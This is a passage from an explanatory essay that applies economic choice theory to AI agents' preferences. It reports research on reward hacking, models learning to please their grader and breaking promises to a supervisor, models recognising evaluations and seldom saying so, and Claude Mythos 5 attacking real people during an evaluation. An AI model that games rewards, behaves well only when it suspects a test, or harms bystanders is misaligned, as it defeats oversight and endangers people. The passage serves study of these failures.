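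Brown and Young's full model, which also lets some features matter more than others, predicted choices better than a version that used only the last goal. A version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model. Their results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour. In contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach yellow lines, and those agents chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a preference for shape found in one maze will hold in another.

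Language models can learn similar shortcuts. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose correct answer was always in position A. The model learned to aim for position A rather than the correct answer.

A model that knows something about its own training can also pursue the reward process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to satisfy the developers. Longer training of the same kind does not separate them, because both earn high rewards.

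Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

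| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had cared only about what its developers wanted, the differences would have been reversed. The documents had to describe both authorities because a model told only about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority on short Python tasks.

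The versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, came from a training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the released product. The documents may also have affected the models in other ways, since both sets made the early version break promises less often. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a model's tendency to follow its grader. Knowing the training reward is therefore not enough to identify the learned goal, which might be a cue that accompanied the reward, a goal from earlier training, or the grader's approval.

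### Models that recognize tests

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training partly because a model may recognize a test when its instructions describe a conflict. When they described such a conflict directly to GPT-5.5, the model treated it as a test in at least one case and wrote the code users would prefer.

Models now commonly recognise when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor.

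If an agent recognizes that it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence of what it will do in real use, although it may not behave differently because of the test. The agent may rank "leak the file in a test" and "leak the file in real use" separately, just as the shopper could rank tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday separately. If it does, its choices in tests place no restriction on its choices elsewhere.

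Suppose an evaluator is 90 per cent confident that a model always behaves well, and assigns the other 10 per cent to the possibility that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. After 1,000 clean runs in which the model suspected a test, she should still be 90 per cent confident, because both hypotheses predicted those results. Forty clean runs in which it suspected nothing would be much more informative. If a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would misbehave in a fifth of such runs, its chance of getting through all forty without misbehaving is about 1 in 7,500.

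IAPS also reports that Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model which didn't mention a test didn't suspect one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, adds that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid reasons.

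The original targets were real, so we cannot redescribe Mythos 5's choice as attacking simulated people and predict that it would leave real people alone. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated.

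Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and awareness of being evaluated as possible explanations. Better training should also improve behaviour in real use, but models that behave well because they are aware of being evaluated may not behave as well there, so the same test results support different predictions.

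### When an as-if model is good enough

A user can often predict an agent without knowing what causes its behaviour. Brown and Young's scores predicted most of their agents' choices without using the 4.8 million numbers inside each network. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues that treating AI agents as if they had goals and beliefs is an increasingly useful way to predict them. In his example, an agent books the wrong flight, and its operator naturally asks what the agent was trying to do.

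Suppose a company's travel agent has booked 5,000 trips as if it were minimizing the fare plus £20 for each hour of travel. The company can reasonably use that formula to budget for next month if the routes are similar, the agent has not changed, and somebody will notice a bad booking in time to cancel it. It doesn't matter whether the agent calculates the formula or follows another rule that gives the same results.

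The formula becomes risky when the company wants to use the agent in a situation where the possible explanations predict different choices. The agent may have been choosing whichever flight appears first, on a website that happens to list the best combination of price and time at the top. That rule fits the 5,000 bookings just as well, but it would lead to bad choices on a website that lists flights alphabetically. The company can test for this without understanding the whole network by shuffling the list, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and checking whether the agent still picks the same flights.

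Retraining is another reason to look for the cause of the agent's behavior, because better planning could help it pursue a goal that nobody had noticed. The need is greatest when mistakes could do serious harm and the agent may be able to tell tests from real use. If the company wanted the agent to move large sums of money without supervision, thousands of clean trials would not rule out that it behaved well because it suspected a test. More trials would not help if the agent could recognize them, so the company would need other evidence of why it behaved well.

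## Evidence from inside trained models and from what they report

When behaviour alone cannot show why an AI agent acts well, a developer can look at the numbers inside it or ask it to explain its behaviour. The economists who argued about maximization between 1938 and 1991 could ask a shopper what she preferred, but they could not read her ranking from her brain. When a model's weights are public, a researcher can record the score the model gives each option just before it chooses. Economists can then examine the mechanism directly, as Hausman recommended doing with a used car's engine.

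### From scores to choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. The conversion, called the softmax rule, gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j,

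where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature. Suppose a model has to answer "A" for tea or "B" for coffee, and ignore every other token. If d is the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature, the rule becomes P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). With a logit gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" about 73 per cent of the time and "B" about 27 per cent. Halving the temperature raises the 73 per cent to 88, and doubling it lowers it to 62. Near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the higher logit.

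In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that choosing a token this way is exactly a random utility model, which economists use for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. In such a model, an option's utility has a systematic part and a random part, and the agent takes the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

Here the logit uᵢ is the systematic part. The random parts εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below z with probability exp(−e⁻ᶻ).

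The proof is short for two options. A beats B when ε_B is less than d + ε_A. For a given ε_A, this has probability exp(−te⁻ᵈ), where t is e raised to the power −ε_A. Averaging over all possible values of ε_A gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) dt = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

which is the softmax rule again.

Daniel McFadden introduced this form of the random utility model in the 1970s to study people's choices. An economist who applies it to shoppers has to assume a distribution for the random part and estimate the systematic part from their purchases. If she applies it to an open-weight model instead, she knows the distribution and can read the systematic part directly.

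### Why the proof excludes nothing

The result places no restriction on which positive probabilities a language model assigns, even though it may sound like a proof that such models maximize utility. For any set of positive probabilities, giving each token a utility of τ × ln(its probability) makes the softmax rule return the same probabilities. A model that picks tea 90 per cent of the time on Monday and 10 per cent on Tuesday has a logit gap of 2.2 on Monday and −2.2 on Tuesday. It still counts as a random utility maximizer, and so does a network with random weights, which writes gibberish.

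The logits depend on the whole prompt, so the utilities can change with each new prompt. Simon's formula exposed this loophole. Hutchison would have been right to call the theorem a tautology, since it follows from the form of the softmax rule.

Buchanan and Foster describe the axioms of rational choice as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" but restrictions that they impose and then test. For example, the logits within a single prompt are numbers, so the ranking they give is always transitive. Only a comparison of separate prompts can reveal a cycle, and transitivity gains empirical content when the economist requires the same utilities to explain the responses to all of them.

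### Six restrictions and twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, none of which reasoned before answering. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and asked for a one-letter answer. They read the logits of the open-weight models, and for the proprietary models they mostly repeated each question and counted the answers.

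They scored six restrictions from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning full compliance.

| Restriction | What counts against it | Average scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability on tokens other than the labels offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Favouring one label when both describe the same portfolio | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a lower return and more risk | 1.00 for all |
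| Transitivity | Preferences that run in a circle across three pairs | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | No crossing from "worse" to "better" as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Odds between two portfolios that shift when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns how strongly a model prefers one option to another, as well as which it prefers. Suppose a model favours portfolio A over B by 73 to 27, and adding a portfolio worse than both makes the odds even. The score for that comparison would be 0.54. If the odds had instead moved to 60 to 40, the model would still rank A first, but the score would be below 1. A low score therefore refutes the claim that the logits measure fixed utilities, but not the claim that the model has a consistent ranking.

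An economist who found this failure in shoppers could blame her assumption about the random part of utility, because similar options may share the same random influences. She could not do so with an open-weight model, where the random part comes from the sampling rule, so the logit gap itself must have changed. Knowing the mechanism removes one of the auxiliary assumptions that economists can normally blame instead of the postulate when a test fails.

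The good scores for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend on a correction. Many models are biased towards a label or position, so Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose a model's logit for tea is 1 higher than its logit for coffee, but the label "A" adds 2 to the logit of whichever drink carries it. The A-minus-B gap is 3 when tea is "A" and 1 when coffee is "A". Half the difference is 1, which is the gap without the bias. The correction recovers the preference for tea, but the model would still usually have chosen coffee when coffee was "A".

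Buchanan and Foster write that this bias has no economic consequence because models show it only when the two portfolios are identical, but the results in their own appendix contradict this. In the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But when a higher return came with more risk, the model chose the same position even after the portfolios swapped places in 14 per cent of cases. This rose to 42 per cent when the researchers' utility formula rated the two portfolios equally. The bias therefore matters most in close decisions, where a person is also most likely to want advice.

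### Risk attitudes, measured and installed

To measure each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that it values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). The difference is large enough to matter. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The formula ranks the riskier one higher if β is below about 0.0054, so Qwen would favour the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

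But some models' estimates change with the wording. When the researchers presented the same information as a compact table, Ministral's β dropped to 0.0043, which would reverse its choice between these portfolios. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it dropped from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4 (31B) stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings tested. We can therefore reasonably speak of Gemma's attitude to risk in this task, but Llama's estimate describes its response to one prompt.

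The researchers then tried to train Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk. They picked a value of β, calculated the odds that an agent with that value should give each pair of portfolios, and adjusted the model's weights until its odds came close. They did this once for a β of 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, and once for 0.0045. On pairs not used in training, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the standard errors they give put both targets slightly outside. The differences between the targets and the measured values are too small to affect many choices.

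The measured values imply that, when choosing between the safer portfolio above and one that returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, the nearly neutral version would take the riskier portfolio about 87 per cent of the time and the cautious version about 30 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained the odds of the model's choices directly, rather than changing a separate preference and observing what the model then chose. The predicted change was largely the change they had trained, so the experiment is a less direct test of the maximization postulate. The prediction could still have failed, because a model that had memorized its training pairs would have failed on new ones. The result is good evidence that one formula can govern a trained model's choices across a range of portfolios. As with models trained to pass GARP tests, it is much weaker evidence about models without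 such training.

The same caution applies to the trained models' high scores on the six restrictions, because Buchanan and Foster's training included penalties for favouring a label, choosing in circles and reacting to a worse third option. Installing a particular preference did not automatically make Llama's choices more coherent. Earlier training that concentrated on the risk target hit that target about as well, but it reduced Llama's score for independence of irrelevant alternatives from 0.92 to 0.59 for the cautious version and 0.36 for the nearly neutral one. With the penalties, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95.

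### A direction that changes choices

A more direct test would be to find something inside a model that represents how much it favours an option, change only that, and see whether the choice changes too. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and fitted a utility to each task. They then looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that predicted those utilities. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, where 1 would be a perfect match.

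Gilg and colleagues called this pattern a preference vector. The vector could predict choices without influencing them, so they tested its influence by adding it to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. Gemma then chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the signs. Adding a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

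This bears on Boland's claim that everybody maximizes something, if the "something" has to be a real goal. Nobody could look for such a goal inside a shopper, but Gilg and colleagues found a quantity inside a model that varies with the model's ranking and helps produce its choices. A constant utility function, or one written down after each choice, could not have passed their test. But an agent could have such a quantity and still choose in circles, if the value it gives an option changes with the alternatives on offer, so a separate test is needed to show that its choices are consistent.

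It is also unclear whose preferences the vector represents. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the vector's usual ranking of harmless tasks above harmful ones reversed, but the same vector could still steer that character's choices. They found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences beneath all the characters. The vector therefore looks more like a shared mechanism for evaluating options than a goal of the model as a whole.

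### Stated beliefs and decisions

Asking a model about itself is the counterpart of the introspection Robbins relied on. The researcher is reading what the model writes rather than introspecting herself, but she can check its report against its choices far more often than she could with a person.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this check on beliefs. They gave models descriptions of patients from four medical settings (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children). They asked in one conversation how likely the patient was to have a condition, and in a separate one asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The baker who told her assistant to expect rain and then baked 150 loaves posed the same problem, but these researchers had hundreds of cases and knew the true diagnoses.

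If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis should add none. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of them. If its diagnoses depend only on the stated probability and randomness, about 12 of those 40 should be ill. If 24 are ill, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated probability.

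All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed this test. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. However, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek and GPT-5, compared with 15 per cent for Llama. Some of the failure may be noise, because a model can give slightly different probabilities when it answers the same question twice. A second test checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one.

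Yamin and colleagues did not need to know what the models valued, but they had to assume that a model's utility depends on its action and the patient's true condition, and not on how the patient is described. They point out that without this restriction any action is trivially rational, as it is when Boland's "something" is left open. The logit proof has the same gap. They also say that passing their test is closer to failing to falsify a report than to proving it, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

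### Reports of trained preferences

Checking a report of preferences is harder, because a model that describes what most people like may happen to be right about itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini randomly chosen preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

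In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlation was close to zero. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. They also describe earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking.

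Accurate choices do not guarantee accurate reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models and tested one with 32 billion parameters at different stages of training.

| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

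The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing, and nobody trained it to give the descriptions. Two smaller models learned to choose almost as well, but their descriptions tended to be misleading, so a researcher who relied only on them would have done worse than by guessing.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the trained weights that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. Their measure of overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. This suggests that an accurate report and the choice it describes often have a common cause inside the model. Robbins and Knight had to assume such a link in people. But some models that reported accurately scored lower than some that did not, so a low score cannot show that a particular model's report is wrong.

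Some researchers doubt that any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for it. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did.

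*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts another example, in which a model can sometimes identify whether its temperature is high or low after writing a sentence, but a different model that reads the sentence can do so just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment with random preferences has strong controls against guessing from the input. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they still worry that training may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings" alongside the habit of choosing them. For an economist who only wants to predict Macbeth's choices, a stored fact is good enough while it remains true, but it becomes unreliable if later training changes the choices without changing the fact. A researcher could test for this by altering a model's choices with something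 like the preference vector and asking about its preferences again. If the choices change and the reports do not, the reports come from something other than what drives the choices.

### One token and a long task

Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to choices between portfolios that a model makes with a single token. Outside that setting, logits are a poor guide to what an agent wants, because they apply to the next token, not to the outcome of the whole answer. Suppose a model offered tea or coffee can reply freely. It begins with "Coffee" 40 per cent of the time, "Tea" 30 per cent, and "I" 30 per cent, and every reply that begins with "I" continues "would like tea". "Coffee" has the highest logit, yet the model asks for tea 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero it would always ask for coffee, so neither the highest logit nor the most frequent result is clearly the model's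 preference.

Reasoning adds further steps between the first logit and the choice. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 (8B) to explain its reasoning before choosing, its estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, enough to reverse its choice between the portfolio returning 6 per cent and the one returning 10 per cent. Reasoning also increased the measured bias towards the first option in three of the four models they tested this way.

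An agent that spends hours on a task may write many thousands of tokens, most of which are useful only for what they lead to. If it has a goal, it should be able to change its words and methods when something blocks its usual route. A purchasing agent whose goal is to find the cheapest tea should try another supplier when a website fails, while one that has only learned to click a certain button may keep clicking. The logits for any one token could come from either agent. Researchers could track an internal measure, such as the preference vector, through the whole task and see whether it still favours the same result after the route changes. They could then alter it halfway through and check whether the agent starts working towards something else. Gilg and colleagues' experiments mainly concern which task a model picks, so they don't establish whether the preference vector would also guide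 the model through to the end of the task.
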